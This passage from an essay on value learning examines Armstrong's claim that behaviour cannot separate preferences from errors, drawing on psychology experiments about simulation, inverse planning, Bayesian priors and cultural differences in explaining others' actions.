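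The equation leaves open how the module E works. One commenter on another of Armstrong's essays, *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, identified E with simulation and thought that people partly choose whether to use it, since a torturer, for example, would find using it painful. But a prison guard who has stopped empathising can still tell that a prisoner is trying to escape, so simulation is probably not the only way people recognise motives. E need not be wholly innate, and psychologists disagree about how much of human thinking comes from culture.

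Armstrong warns that these modules work well only in typical situations. He expects them to start failing if people modify themselves arbitrarily or create strange new beings, such as AIs or mergers of humans and AIs. He considers the universe of *Star Trek* more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight exaggerations of modern humans, while people in seventh-century China would have thought about society and good behaviour in ways very foreign to us. But he counts even those people as typical compared with the minds that could exist.

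The modules also differ somewhat between people and cultures. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans typically explained behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. An American flatmate might explain Ana's behaviour by her weak will, and an Indian flatmate by the bakery next to her bus stop.

Armstrong concludes that people can mostly trust their intuitions when predicting others, but that his theorem matters more for anyone programming an AI powerful enough to transform the world in unpredictable ways. Programmers can also build their own modules into a system without noticing. In his example, a team collects examples of clickbait and adjusts a classifier until the results look right. The programmers are using their own E and P to judge which articles people would click on but wouldn't really want to read.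 Armstrong doesn't object to this as such, but he expects the classifier to do badly in new situations and sometimes on people unlike the programmers.

### Do people really simulate?

Two brain-imaging studies support the idea that people use their own valuation process to model someone else's. In *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions* (Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2012), 36 people played a gambling game. Each turn, they chose between two abstract images, one of which would pay out. They could see how much each image would pay but had to learn from experience how likely it was to win. In a second task, they watched another player play the same game and earned a fixed reward for each choice they predicted correctly. They believed the player was an earlier participant, but it was a computer program that weighed odds and payoffs without any aversion to risk.

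Most of the subjects (23 of 36) were risk-averse in their own play and chose the likelier image more often than a risk-neutral player would. If they had asked themselves what they would do, they would have predicted too much caution. Instead, their predictions closely followed how often the program chose the likelier image. When Suzuki and colleagues ran a further experiment that included a risk-averse program, the subjects' predictions followed that program's choices too.

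The model that best explained the subjects' predictions combined two kinds of learning. Subjects learned from surprises in the other player's winnings, much as they would from their own, and also from the player's unexpected choices. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, tracked surprises about winnings both when subjects played and when they simulated the other player. Activity in other prefrontal areas tracked surprises about choices. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that people use their own valuation process when they simulate someone else, but that this is not sufficient for learning how that person decides. Hiroyuki Nakahara, who led the work, suggested that learning from choices may become quite important when the other person has different values.

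The first part of this finding has held up fairly well. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that a meta-analysis confirmed that the ventromedial region responds to surprises about rewards, whether the reward goes to oneself or to someone else.

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) varied the other person's tastes. They recruited 50 people and analysed data from 43. Each subject ranked ten foods and then learned the tastes of two players, one whose preferences were like the subject's own and one whose preferences were very different. Both players were again computer programs, though the subjects thought they were watching real people. Before going on, every subject could correctly state how each player ranked the foods.

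The subjects then watched each player choose between slot machines 100 times. The machines gave out three foods with different probabilities, but the subjects never saw which food came out. In another 50 rounds per player, the subjects chose a machine themselves, knowing they would receive a food from one of their choices at the end. To get something they liked, they had to work out from the player's choices what each machine tended to give, then choose according to their own tastes.

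Participants found the best machine for themselves about equally often with either player. But with the dissimilar player, they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often, and they performed worse overall (p = 0.04, one-tailed). The rank correlation between their choices and the player's, each measured by the chooser's own tastes, was 0.7 with the similar player and 0.6 with the dissimilar one. A model that inferred the hidden foods explained participants' choices better than a copying model did, even when Collette and colleagues allowed the copying model to reverse the dissimilar player's choices.

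While subjects watched each of the two players, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of each choice according to that player's tastes. Collette and colleagues found no region where activity tracked the value of the player's choices according to the subject's own tastes. Subjects whose brain activity tracked the dissimilar player's values more closely also did better at choosing for themselves (correlation 0.39).

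People therefore seem able to substitute someone else's tastes for their own, though slightly less accurately. But neither experiment tests whether they can separate wants from errors, because no subject had to decide whether a player who kept choosing a poor machine liked bad food or was making a mistake. Suzuki's subjects knew that the player wanted the displayed rewards and mainly had to work out what the player had learned about the odds. Collette's subjects knew the players' tastes in advance, and the model that fitted them best had a built-in rule for how a player turns tastes into choices.

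The experiments are also consistent with a rival to simulation, the view that people reason from a general theory of how others choose. In *People learn other people’s preferences through inverse decision-making*, for example, participants judged which of two choices was stronger evidence of a preference, and a model that ran a decision process in reverse predicted their answers. Participants could have reached those answers by running their own decision process or by applying a theory about other people's.

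### Mistaking one's own tastes for someone else's

Simulation goes wrong if the observer forgets to take out her own tastes, because she then assumes that R_A = R_F as well as p_A = p_F, which leaves nothing to infer. The psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described a general version of this mistake in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most other students would make the same choice they did.

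Some reliance on one's own mind is reasonable, since one's own answer is evidence of what people are like and may be the only evidence one has. It becomes a mistake when someone keeps relying on it after learning more about the other person. Suzuki's and Collette's subjects mostly avoided this mistake, but they had a lot of help, since they either saw every choice the player made or were taught the player's tastes. A commenter on *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind* pointed out that unusual people get little from imagining how they would feel in someone else's position unless they also account for much of that person's real psychology.

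Conversations between autistic and non-autistic people might show what happens when minds differ in more than taste. If understanding depends on similarity, two autistic people should understand each other about as well as two non-autistic people do, and mixed pairs should do worse. Crompton and colleagues found this pattern in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). They arranged 72 adults in chains of eight. The first person in each chain heard a story, and each person retold it to the next. Autistic chains preserved the story about as well as non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost details faster and their members reported less rapport. But the study had only nine chains, three of each kind.

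The much larger study by Crompton and colleagues, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), did not replicate the earlier result about information transfer. It had 311 participants, and its autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains passed on the story about equally well. People still tended to report better rapport with partners from their own group.

Retelling a story is different from inferring what someone wants. A listener can repeat every detail without any idea why the teller cares about it, so the 2025 result doesn't show that simulation works between very different minds. But it does remove what looked like good evidence that such simulation fails. Collette's experiment bears more directly on preferences, and in it a difference in tastes alone affected performance only modestly.

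### Which of the flatmate's own choices are mistakes?

The flatmate can run her own planner on Ana's possible wants only if she knows which part of her mind is the planner. When she imagines wanting to be healthy but eating the cake anyway, she calls this giving in. But the theorem applies to her too, so her meals also fit an account in which she wants cake and wrongly resists it at breakfast. If that account is true, her simulation of Ana still predicts the right meals, but she will misdescribe Ana the same way she misdescribes herself. So simulation seems only to move the problem from Ana to the flatmate.

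She does know more about herself than about Ana. A craving feels different from a resolution, and both feel different from regret. This helps, but she still has to interpret the feelings, because her regret about the cake could be sound judgement or one more symptom of the scruple. On Armstrong's account, she interprets them by applying her empathy module to herself, so she relies on the same assumptions as before.

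If no facts about people settle what they want, it is also unclear how anyone could misread another person. In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong answers that people's ways of reading each other agree closely enough to form a rough "universal human theory of mind", and that a reading is wrong when it deviates from this theory. Because the agreement is imperfect, he accepts that some uncertainty about the standard will always remain. Others would say that the shared assumptions are simply true. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong regards this as a slight difference of emphasis, because both sides accept the same assumptions and draw the same conclusions.

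The difference might matter more than Armstrong suggests. If nearly everyone mistook a harmless pleasure for a weakness, the shared theory of mind would include that mistake, and by his definition the few people who recognized the mistake would be the ones in error.

Even so, moving the problem from Ana to the flatmate is useful. An observer who simulates other people can separate wants from errors once, for herself, and reuse the result for everyone whose mind is enough like hers, instead of starting afresh with each person she meets. But if she is wrong about herself, she will be wrong about all of them, and those who share her mistake will tell her she is right.

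### Same species, different cultures

Whether other minds are enough like hers depends partly on evolution. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who also defended simulation, suggested that natural selection has made humans "a population of hyper-similar individuals", which would help explain why simulation is reliable. He admitted that firm scientific evidence for this would be hard to get.

Schulz (2025) explains the argument in *Intraspecific economics* by comparing minds with livers. Everyone needs a working liver, so selection pushes all human livers towards working the same way. Humans also share their ancestry and differ genetically by only about 0.1%. How people evaluate things affects what they do, and therefore whether they survive, so one might expect evaluation to work much the same way in everyone too.

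Schulz doesn't find this convincing. Things that are broadly similar can still differ in ways that matter. Most sugar maple leaves, for example, are between 3 and 6 inches across, so some are twice as wide as others. Selection also doesn't always favour a single solution. Tibetan highlanders, for instance, seem to produce haemoglobin differently from other populations. His main objection is that human minds evolved to learn from culture, so people may have inherited a system for acquiring preferences from those around them instead of one universal set of preferences.

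Schulz targets comparisons of how strongly different people want things, such as whether Ana or her flatmate would enjoy the last slice more. Behaviour alone reveals little about this, since the reward functions R and αR + c can produce the same choices. When the flatmate simulates Ana, she uses her own intensity of wanting in place of Ana's, which is reliable only if the two are similar. Schulz thinks it plausible that culture teaches people how intensely to want things. Some cultures tell stories that praise moderation, while others tell of the biblical Jacob, who tears his clothes in grief and refuses to be comforted.

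He illustrates this with a simulated society of ten families. Each family starts with a random farming method and a random *utility scale*, which stands for how intensely its members value things. The family with the best farming method determines the society's founding myth, which teaches both that family's method and its scale. Later generations move towards both, although the scale doesn't affect their survival. Almost everyone ended up with a scale between 70 and 80 out of 100 in one run, and between 25 and 35 in another, purely because different families had shaped the myth. Schulz concludes that comparisons between members of the same culture may sometimes be possible. The model is deliberately simple and shows only that scales could spread in this way.

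This damages simulation less than it seems to, because the procedure already treats Ana's wants as unknown. If Ana grew up loving a dish that disgusts the flatmate, the flatmate can still ask what she herself would do if she loved it. She can say less about how much Ana cares, but she can still find out which foods Ana prefers. The damage would be greater if culture also shaped people's planners, for example what tempts them or how far ahead they think. Miller's study suggests that culture affects at least how people explain behaviour. If it also affects how they err, the flatmate may be able to infer what Ana wants mainly because they grew up in similar places.

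## Prior assumptions about what people want and how they err

A flatmate who has never been tempted by cake can't learn much by imagining herself in Ana's place. But she may know that many people want to eat better than they do and that their resolutions tend to fail at night. From this she could reach the same conclusion about Ana as someone who does imagine being her. Psychologists often model such reasoning as *inverse planning*, which means explaining an action by inferring the goals and beliefs that would have led a planner to choose it.

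### Wants, beliefs and biases in one formula

The flatmate starts with a range of possible Anas. Each has a reward function R, a set of beliefs b (for example, that there is no fruit left) and a planner p. So far, beliefs have counted as part of the planner, but it helps to list them separately, because a false belief and a weak will call for different remedies. After seeing Ana's actions, a, the flatmate applies Bayes' rule:

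P(R, b, p | a) ∝ P(a | R, b, p) × P(R, b, p)

The last term, the *prior*, is how probable the flatmate thought each possible Ana was beforehand. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is the probability that someone with those wants, beliefs and habits would act as Ana did. The flatmate multiplies the two for each possible Ana and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

If two possible Anas would act identically, their likelihoods are equal, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other. If the flatmate gives some possible Ana a prior of zero, that version's probability stays at zero whatever Ana does.

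### How a repeated mistake comes to look like a preference

The usual planner is noisy rationality, under which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). When β = 0, the person chooses at random. The noise can represent carelessness or reasons the observer can't see.

Suppose the flatmate looks only at the evenings and sees Ana eat cake on 90 out of 100. The formula fits best when β times the difference in value between cake and fruit is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the flatmate infers that Ana prefers cake. The formula always gives the better of two options at least an even chance of being chosen, so if Ana preferred fruit, the probability of her choosing cake 100 times in a row would be less than 1 in 10³⁰. Even if the flatmate began with odds of a million to one that Ana prefers fruit, 20 straight evenings of cake would bring those odds to about even, provided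 that a cake-lover would eat cake almost every evening.

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that allows only random errors can predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. More data makes the error worse because, under the model, each cigarette is further evidence that the person wants to smoke.

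Evans and colleagues address this problem by letting the planner make systematic errors. In their model, people discount the future hyperbolically, as Skalse and Abate's gym member does. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience and varies from person to person. The model also includes two types of agent. A *Naive* agent expects to stick to its present plan but later departs from it, while a *Sophisticated* agent foresees that it will change its mind and plans around that.

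What an observer infers from Ana's meals depends on which errors the observer allows. Suppose that cake gives her 4 units of pleasure as she eats it and 6 units of displeasure a step later, and that fruit is worth 0. Without discounting, cake is worth −2, so she is better off with fruit. If k is 1, cake looks worth 4 − 6/2 = 1 at the moment of choice and she eats it. If k is 0.2, it looks worth 4 − 6/1.2 = −1 and she doesn't. If her k rose from 0.2 at breakfast to 1 at night, she would eat as she actually does, with fruit in the morning and cake in the evening. But Evans and colleagues give each agent a single k, and with these numbers no single k produces both choices. An observer using their model would have to attribute the difference to noise or suppose that Ana's tastes change with the hour.

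### Ana's odds before and after the lock

Suppose the flatmate considers two possibilities. Either Ana wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation at night, or she loves cake and holds back at breakfast because of a needless scruple. The flatmate puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the first, based on what she knows of people.

She then watches for 100 days. If each hypothesis gives the usual fruit and cake a probability of 0.9 per day, each gives the whole record a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds are still 3 to 1, and ten years of the same behavior wouldn't change them.

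Now Ana pays a neighbour to keep the cake locked away. Some people who know that they give in to temptation take such precautions, as a Sophisticated agent would, so the flatmate gives this a probability of 0.3 if Ana is tempted. If Ana loves cake, she gives it 0.01. The new odds are

3 × (0.3 / 0.01) = 90 to 1

The flatmate has learned more from one unusual action than from 100 ordinary days. But the enlarged policy, which now includes paying the neighbour, has a negated pair too, in which Ana's scruple also makes her lock the cake away. By construction, this Ana pays the neighbour with probability 0.3, just as the tempted Ana does. The flatmate reached 90 to 1 because she had considered only cake-lovers whose scruple applies just at breakfast.

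Suppose that she had given a tenth of the cake-lover's share to this more thorough kind of scruple.

| What Ana is like | Share before | Probability of the lock | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants health, gives in at night | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Loves cake, has scruples only at breakfast | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Loves cake, and has scruples that extend to locks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The odds that Ana wants health are then 0.9 to 0.039, or about 23 to 1. Further precautions of the same kind would eliminate the second row but not the third, so the odds could approach but not exceed 30 to 1. If the flatmate had given the whole share to the third row, she would have learned nothing from the lock.

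She may have good reason to think such thorough scruples are rare. But that is a belief about which planners people have, and she can't learn this from watching Ana.

### Telling an error from another want

When someone takes a detour, an observer can attribute it to clumsiness or suppose that the person wanted something along the way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) studied how people choose between such explanations. Their subjects watched a dot, which they understood to be an intelligent alien, move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers compared the subjects' judgements with three models, all of which assumed a noisily rational alien that tries to keep its path short. In the first model the alien has one fixed goal, in the second it can change its goal, and in the third it can stop at a subgoal on the way. They also compared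 the judgements with a simple heuristic based only on the alien's latest move.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals, at various moments in 99 animations. The changing-goal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.96 for the heuristic, 0.93 for the subgoal model and 0.82 for the fixed-goal model. The heuristic failed mainly where the wall in the maze had a gap. If the alien had walked around the wall, subjects rated goal A almost twice as likely as goal B, even when its latest steps fit both equally well. They considered what the alien could have done but didn't, since an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap.

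The fixed-goal model fitted best with a β of 0.5 and the changing-goal model with a β of 2. An observer who assumes a single goal has to explain every change of direction as noise, and so infers a much less competent alien. In a second experiment, 16 people judged the alien's earlier goals after seeing its whole path, and the best β for the changing-goal model fell to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the new instructions mentioned that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. If so, one sentence in the instructions changed how competent the subjects expected the alien to be.

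In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which way the alien would go from a new starting point. When the alien had repeatedly detoured through the same square, they expected it to do so again. Only the subgoal model predicted their answers well (a correlation of 0.96, against −0.03 for the fixed-goal model).

One could explain any path perfectly by making every square along it a subgoal, just as one could explain Ana's behavior by saying she is greedy and wants to do exactly what she does. The subgoal model avoids such explanations by giving complicated goals a lower prior. Simplicity is a useful guide here because the planner is already fixed, and an alien that moves efficiently toward its goals needs a reason for a long detour. Baker and colleagues list noisy rationality among the assumptions that future research should test. Their experiments couldn't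 test it because every model they compared relied on it and the subjects knew from the start that the alien was pursuing a goal.

The donut-shop study by Evans and colleagues gave observers more kinds of error to choose from. Their model infers a character's tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise together. When a character sets out for the vegetarian cafe and ends up in the donut shop, the main possibilities are that it is very erratic or that it is Naive about temptation. If it is Naive, the cafe must be worth more to it than the donuts, or it wouldn't have set out that way. But the cafe can't be worth very much more, or the character would have walked on.

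A false belief is a third possible explanation. In one version, the noodle shop on the map is closed, and a character takes the long way to the cafe. The character may be avoiding the donut shop, or may have wanted noodles and not known the noodle shop was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the trip to the donut shop in their own words and 40 to explain the long walk. All but a few of the answers fit one of four kinds of explanation that the model could express. For both trips, the three most plausible kinds were the same in the model and among the subjects. False beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation, which in the model explains the route only if the values of the two places fall within a narrow range.

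The character visited the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and the model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the cafe. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues compare the 59% with the 54% of subjects who chose the cafe, but the match is weaker than it looks because the first figure is one reasoner's confidence and the second is a share of people.

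The model doesn't include a character who wants donuts but foolishly sets out for a salad. Subjects who wrote their own explanations could have suggested one, but they probably seldom did, since few of their answers fell outside the four kinds. This suggests that people rarely think of the negated explanation. It doesn't show that they are right to ignore it, because the character on the map had no real preferences to check their answers against. Evans and colleagues want future researchers to find a standard other than human judgement.

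### How observers know which way a choice points

Noisy rationality excludes negated pairs by requiring β to be positive, which rules out half of all pairs of β and values before anyone makes a choice. A negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the worse option. Reversing the signs of both β and the values v leaves every choice probability unchanged, because (−β) × (−v) = βv.

Observers may also know whether the values are positive or negative. In *People learn other people’s preferences through inverse decision-making*, the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices between sets of items. The items were sweets for about half of the students, who ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet, X. For the other students, the items were electric shocks, and they ranked the choices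 by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

If someone takes a bag containing only sweet X instead of a bag with four other sweets, they probably love X. Taking X and three other sweets instead of a single sweet shows very little, since nearly anyone would do that. Jern and colleagues modelled this reasoning by inverting a model of a noisily rational chooser, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average rankings for sweets and about 0.9 for shocks. A version that considered only how probable the choice would be if X were the favourite, and ignored how probable the choice was overall, did much worse, with a correlation of −0.51 for sweets.

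The two groups saw the same patterns of choice but ranked many of them very differently. Choosing a larger set than necessary is weak evidence that someone likes sweet X but strong evidence that someone tolerates shock X. Jern and colleagues reproduced this difference by assuming, before observing any choice, an average value of +4 for each sweet and −4 for each shock. The students therefore used their knowledge that people like sweets and dislike pain to settle whether the items had positive or negative value, which a negated pair leaves open.

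The experiment gives less evidence about which planner people assume. Jern and colleagues tried three different rules for turning values into choices, and for sweets all three gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.98. The researchers assumed that errors are random, and no student had to consider false beliefs or temptation. Some students may also have used shortcuts. In the group that ranked shocks, a rule based on a single feature of the choices described 21 of 39 students better than the model did.

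Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people learn what others care about from many of their choices. In their game, a chooser picks one of two ways to divide points with another player. Their *Utility Bayesian Model* represents an observer's beliefs as probabilities over the weights the chooser gives to its own points, the other player's points and, in fuller versions, being ahead or behind. After each choice, the observer raises the probability of the weights that made that choice likely.

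In the first experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer players with fixed preferences. Stanley and colleagues scored each model by how badly it predicted the participants' answers, so lower is better. Their own model scored 5,811. A version that never learned scored 10,684, and one that considered only the player's latest choice scored 12,058. They also tried more than 15,000 models in which observers sort players into a few fixed types, such as selfish or competitive. The best of these scored about 8,470, so the participants seem to have thought of motives as matters of degree, at least in this game.

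One of the four players always took the option that gave it fewer points. Stanley and colleagues call this player "masochistic" and give its own points a weight of −1. But a player that wanted points and always picked the wrong option would make the same choices. Their model can't represent this second player because the model requires the equivalent of a positive β. The two descriptions form a negated pair. Participants only predicted choices, and both descriptions predict the same ones, so we can't tell from the results which description the participants believed.

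### Where the priors come from

People bring assumptions about others even to very brief encounters. If a stranger grabs your scarf to wipe tomato juice off her face, you will probably be angrier than if she uses it to stop her child's bleeding, even though the scarf is ruined either way. In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides use this example to argue that people track how much others value their welfare. Their participants saw a partner decide twice whether to take money or let the participant have some, and then predicted five more of the partner's decisions. The participants knew the partners were computer-generated, and the money was imaginary.

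In two studies, with 63 and 67 people, participants' average predictions correlated at 0.978 and 0.988 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Two choices are far too few to learn from scratch how people trade their own welfare against someone else's. Quillien and colleagues point out that the observer needs specific assumptions about how people make such decisions, in addition to general statistical ability.

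The researchers measured part of the prior directly by asking participants what 20 imagined acquaintances would do, without showing any of the acquaintances' earlier choices. On average, participants expected an acquaintance to value a dollar for the participant about as much as 55 cents for himself, though the estimates varied widely. The ideal observer matched participants' predictions better with this prior than with one based on how people actually play the game.

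Stanley and colleagues also found a gap between what people expect and what people do. In a second experiment, 73 people took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices. The predictors correctly expected the choosers to care mostly about themselves. The choosers weighted their own points about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. But the predictors also expected the choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead, when in fact the choosers minded being ahead more. If people learn such priors by watching each other, they don't learn them very accurately.

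Observing people's choices can weaken a wrong prior of this kind. Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 pairs of players and found that observers who began with confident beliefs took longer to change them but still moved toward the truth over 24 rounds. However, no observed choice changes the prior odds between a decomposition and its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann claim that people don't learn their shared priors from observation. The obvious alternative is *hierarchical learning*, in which experience of many people shapes the prior for the next one. Baker and colleagues sketch a model of this general kind for deciding whether a moving object is an agent at all. Its upper level chooses between kinds of explanation, such as intentional action and lifeless motion, and its lower level chooses a particular goal. One can use the same structure to learn about people in general. Let φ describe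 what people tend to want and how they tend to err. After watching n people, the flatmate has

P(φ | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(φ) × Πᵢ [ Σ P(aᵢ | R, p) × P(R, p | φ) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of R and p that person i might have. What she learns about φ then becomes her prior for Ana.

The 0.3 in the lock example might come from 20 people whom the flatmate has known to struggle with food, six of whom asked someone to hide food from them. But to count those 20 as struggling, she had already decided which of their choices were slips. Suppose φ holds that people mostly want to be healthy and give in when they are tired. Its mirror image, φ′, holds that people mostly want cake and deny themselves when they are rested. Replacing every (p, R) in φ with (−p, −R) gives φ′ and leaves the probability of each person's behaviour unchanged. The products are therefore equal, and observing even 20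 million people doesn't change the odds between φ and φ′.

Watching many people can help the flatmate rule out one degenerate explanation, a planner that ignores wants. If she assumes that people all have the same planner and differ only in what they want, she can reject this explanation as soon as two people act differently in the same situation. She still can't rule out the greedy explanation, because each person might want to do exactly what he or she does.

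To choose between φ and φ′, the flatmate has to assume something about what people want or how they choose, though the assumption can be modest. Suppose she assumes that hardly anyone wants to miss a bus or burn a hand on the stove. She can then observe that people do these things more often when they are tired. She learns from this that tired people make more mistakes, but only because she had already assumed that missed buses and burns are usually mistakes. If she also assumes that tiredness affects eating in the same way, she has a reason to distrust Ana's evening choice more than her morning one. This second assumption is less secure, since being tired might make people clumsy without making them greedy.

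People seem to make some assumption of this sort from infancy. Baker and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants between six and twelve months old watched simple shapes move toward a goal. The infants expected a shape to keep taking an efficient route even after the surroundings changed. Infants who expect this are assuming something like a positive β, which is a crude version of what philosophers call charity, the policy of interpreting others as mostly sensible.

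These experiments don't show that the assumption is innate, because six-month-olds have already watched people and tried to reach things themselves. But watching alone can't have taught them that people move toward what they want rather than away from it, so Armstrong and Mindermann are right about at least one of the priors that people share.

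## Cultural scripts and norms

An infant who expects people to move efficiently toward their goals still doesn't know what most of those goals are. Much of what people know about each other's goals comes from *scripts*. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson used the term for shared knowledge of how a familiar kind of situation normally goes. In their best-known example, a customer enters a restaurant hungry, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If someone mentions that Ana ordered soup, left a tip and went home, listeners assume she ate the soup.

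A flatmate who sees Ana walk into a restaurant can guess her goal before she does anything else. The flatmate also knows what Ana is allowed to do there (she can send the soup back but not go into the kitchen and fix it) and which mistakes people commonly make. If Ana walks out without paying, she has probably forgotten. That explanation wouldn't occur to anyone who didn't know that customers pay. In Bayesian terms, a cultural script provides a prior over wants and errors for one kind of situation.

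The same action can belong to different scripts in different places. Macmillan's *Culture*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, quotes travel advice that pushing in busy places isn't considered rude in Italy. A visitor with a strict idea of queueing might think a man is hostile when he only wants to reach the counter. The chapter also describes patients in some Southeast Asian cultures who don't want a prognosis. They believe that only God knows when someone will die naturally, so a doctor who knew the date must be planning to kill them. A patient who reasons well from that belief still misjudges the doctor's intentions.

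Local knowledge also affects what people assume about strangers. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments with participants from many countries. In one, participants saw a blank map of an invented city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans placed the rich person further north than the poor person, by about one standard deviation. Participants in Hong Kong, where wealth is concentrated in the south, placed the rich person further south, by about half a standard deviation. The results show people applying what they know of home to a place they know nothing about, although the task was to guess an address rather than a preference.

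### Learning to interpret and learning to be interpretable

Culture might help people understand each other by teaching them how to interpret what others do. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argue in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014) that people learn to work out what others think and feel much as they learn to read print. Infants have automatic expectations about behaviour, on this view, but adults teach children the skill of explicit reasoning about minds by talking to them. When an adult tells a child that a baby is crying because he wants his bear, the child gets an interpretation that she could not have derived from the crying. She gets her normative assumptions from her teachers, who got theirs from their own teachers.

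In *Empathy is not in our genes*, Heyes makes a similar argument about feeling what others feel. A baby can't see her own face when she winces, so she has to learn which expression goes with which feeling. Adults help by copying her. Heyes cites studies in which Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. Infant and caregiver matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79% of these cases the adult was imitating the infant.

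Adults can also unlearn matching emotional responses. In one experiment, subjects repeatedly saw another person in distress, paired with something pleasant for themselves. After only 16 trials, they reacted to the other person's emotions with indifference or with what the experimenters called envy and sadism. Heyes found no evidence that people learn matching responses more easily than mismatched ones. But the experiment measured how subjects felt, and someone who enjoys another person's distress may still recognise it as distress.

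If Heyes is right, similar upbringings may explain much of the agreement that Armstrong attributes to lazy evolution. Her theory predicts that empathy varies between cultures. A study of more than 100,000 people from 63 countries found higher empathic concern in collectivist cultures, which emphasise ties to family and group. But the study measured concern for people, which is different from understanding them, and Heyes says dedicated cross-cultural studies are still needed.

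People also train each other to be easier to interpret, which philosophers call *mindshaping*. *The impact of culture on mindreading* (Lavelle, 2019) quotes Tadeusz Zawidzki, who describes it as making behaviour "more homogeneous and hence easier to predict and interpret". Victoria McGeer similarly argues that everyday talk about beliefs and wants regulates people as well as describing them. If Ana announces that she is on a diet, her friends will expect her to keep to it and will tease her when she doesn't. After enough teasing, she will either keep to the diet or stop announcing it. Either way, what she says becomes a better guide to what she does.

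Lavelle discusses a lecturer who tells an underachieving student that she knows he wants to do well. The lecturer is partly trying to get him to adopt that wish. Likewise, when a Chinese parent tells a girl that her sister did something because she is "a good daughter", the parent is both explaining the sister's behaviour and instructing the girl. On Zawidzki's account, someone who shapes another person's behaviour needn't think about minds at all, as long as the behaviour changes in the intended way.

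Mindshaping, the process by which families and teachers make people more predictable, changes the inference problem. The theorem that behavior alone cannot separate values from rationality covers every possible agent, but people only have to interpret others who have been through years of this shaping, so even a crude interpreter may do well. Some interpretations also become true because someone voiced them. For example, a student who is told that he wants to do well may come to want it.

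This narrower population still contains negated pairs. Two children could behave identically in every situation, even though one has the decomposition (p, R) and the other has (−p, −R). Their parents praise and scold the behaviour they see, so they treat both children the same way. The children also respond in the same way, since their responses are part of the policy they share. So although training can remove strange behaviour from a population, it can't remove one of these decompositions and leave the other.

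### One act, two explanations

Joan Miller's 1984 study, which Armstrong cites, shows how far interpretations can differ. She asked people in Chicago and in Mysore, in southern India, to describe two good deeds and two bad ones and explain why the person acted that way. According to Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross*, 45% of the Americans' explanations of the bad deeds referred to the wrongdoer's personality and 15% to the context. The figures for the Indians were 15% and 32%. American children aged eight to eleven referred to personality in 13% of their explanations, and 15-year-olds in 30%, which suggests that people learn this habit as they grow up.

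The participants chose their own examples, so the Americans may have described nastier people. Miller therefore gave American students some of the Indian participants' stories, with dollars in place of rupees. In one, a lawyer riding his motorcycle to court has an accident, and his passenger falls off. He takes the passenger to hospital but leaves for court without waiting for a diagnosis, and the passenger later dies. An Indian adult explained that the lawyer had a duty to his client, that he might have been confused, and that the injury might not have looked serious. An American said the lawyer was irresponsible, in shock and "aggressive in pursuing career success".

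Both explanations attribute a motive to the lawyer, but they imply different behavior in other situations. He would probably also have left the hospital for a profitable business meeting if he was ambitious, but probably not if he was doing his duty. Observers couldn't tell from the story which motive he had, so each assumed a familiar kind.

In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) found a similar contrast in newspaper reports of two mass shootings, one by a Chinese graduate student and one by an Irish-American postal worker. American papers wrote about a bad temper and mental instability, while Chinese-language papers wrote about a poor relationship with an adviser and the pressure on top students. In a separate study, American and Chinese students saw the causes of social events differently but agreed about physical events. This suggests that the two groups have different theories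 about people, since a general tendency to notice context should have affected their judgments of physical events too.

A later review by Choi and colleagues concluded that East Asians also explain behaviour by character, but give more weight to circumstances than Westerners do. The 2010 study *What Counts as a Choice?* reported a related difference: Indians were less likely than Americans to see actions as choices. This matters because an act that nobody chose reveals no preference. The study's entry in FORRT's public database of replications lists one that failed, one with mixed results and one that succeeded. In the successful one, which had over 400 participants, Indians marked fewer choices than Americans but did not differ on a control task.

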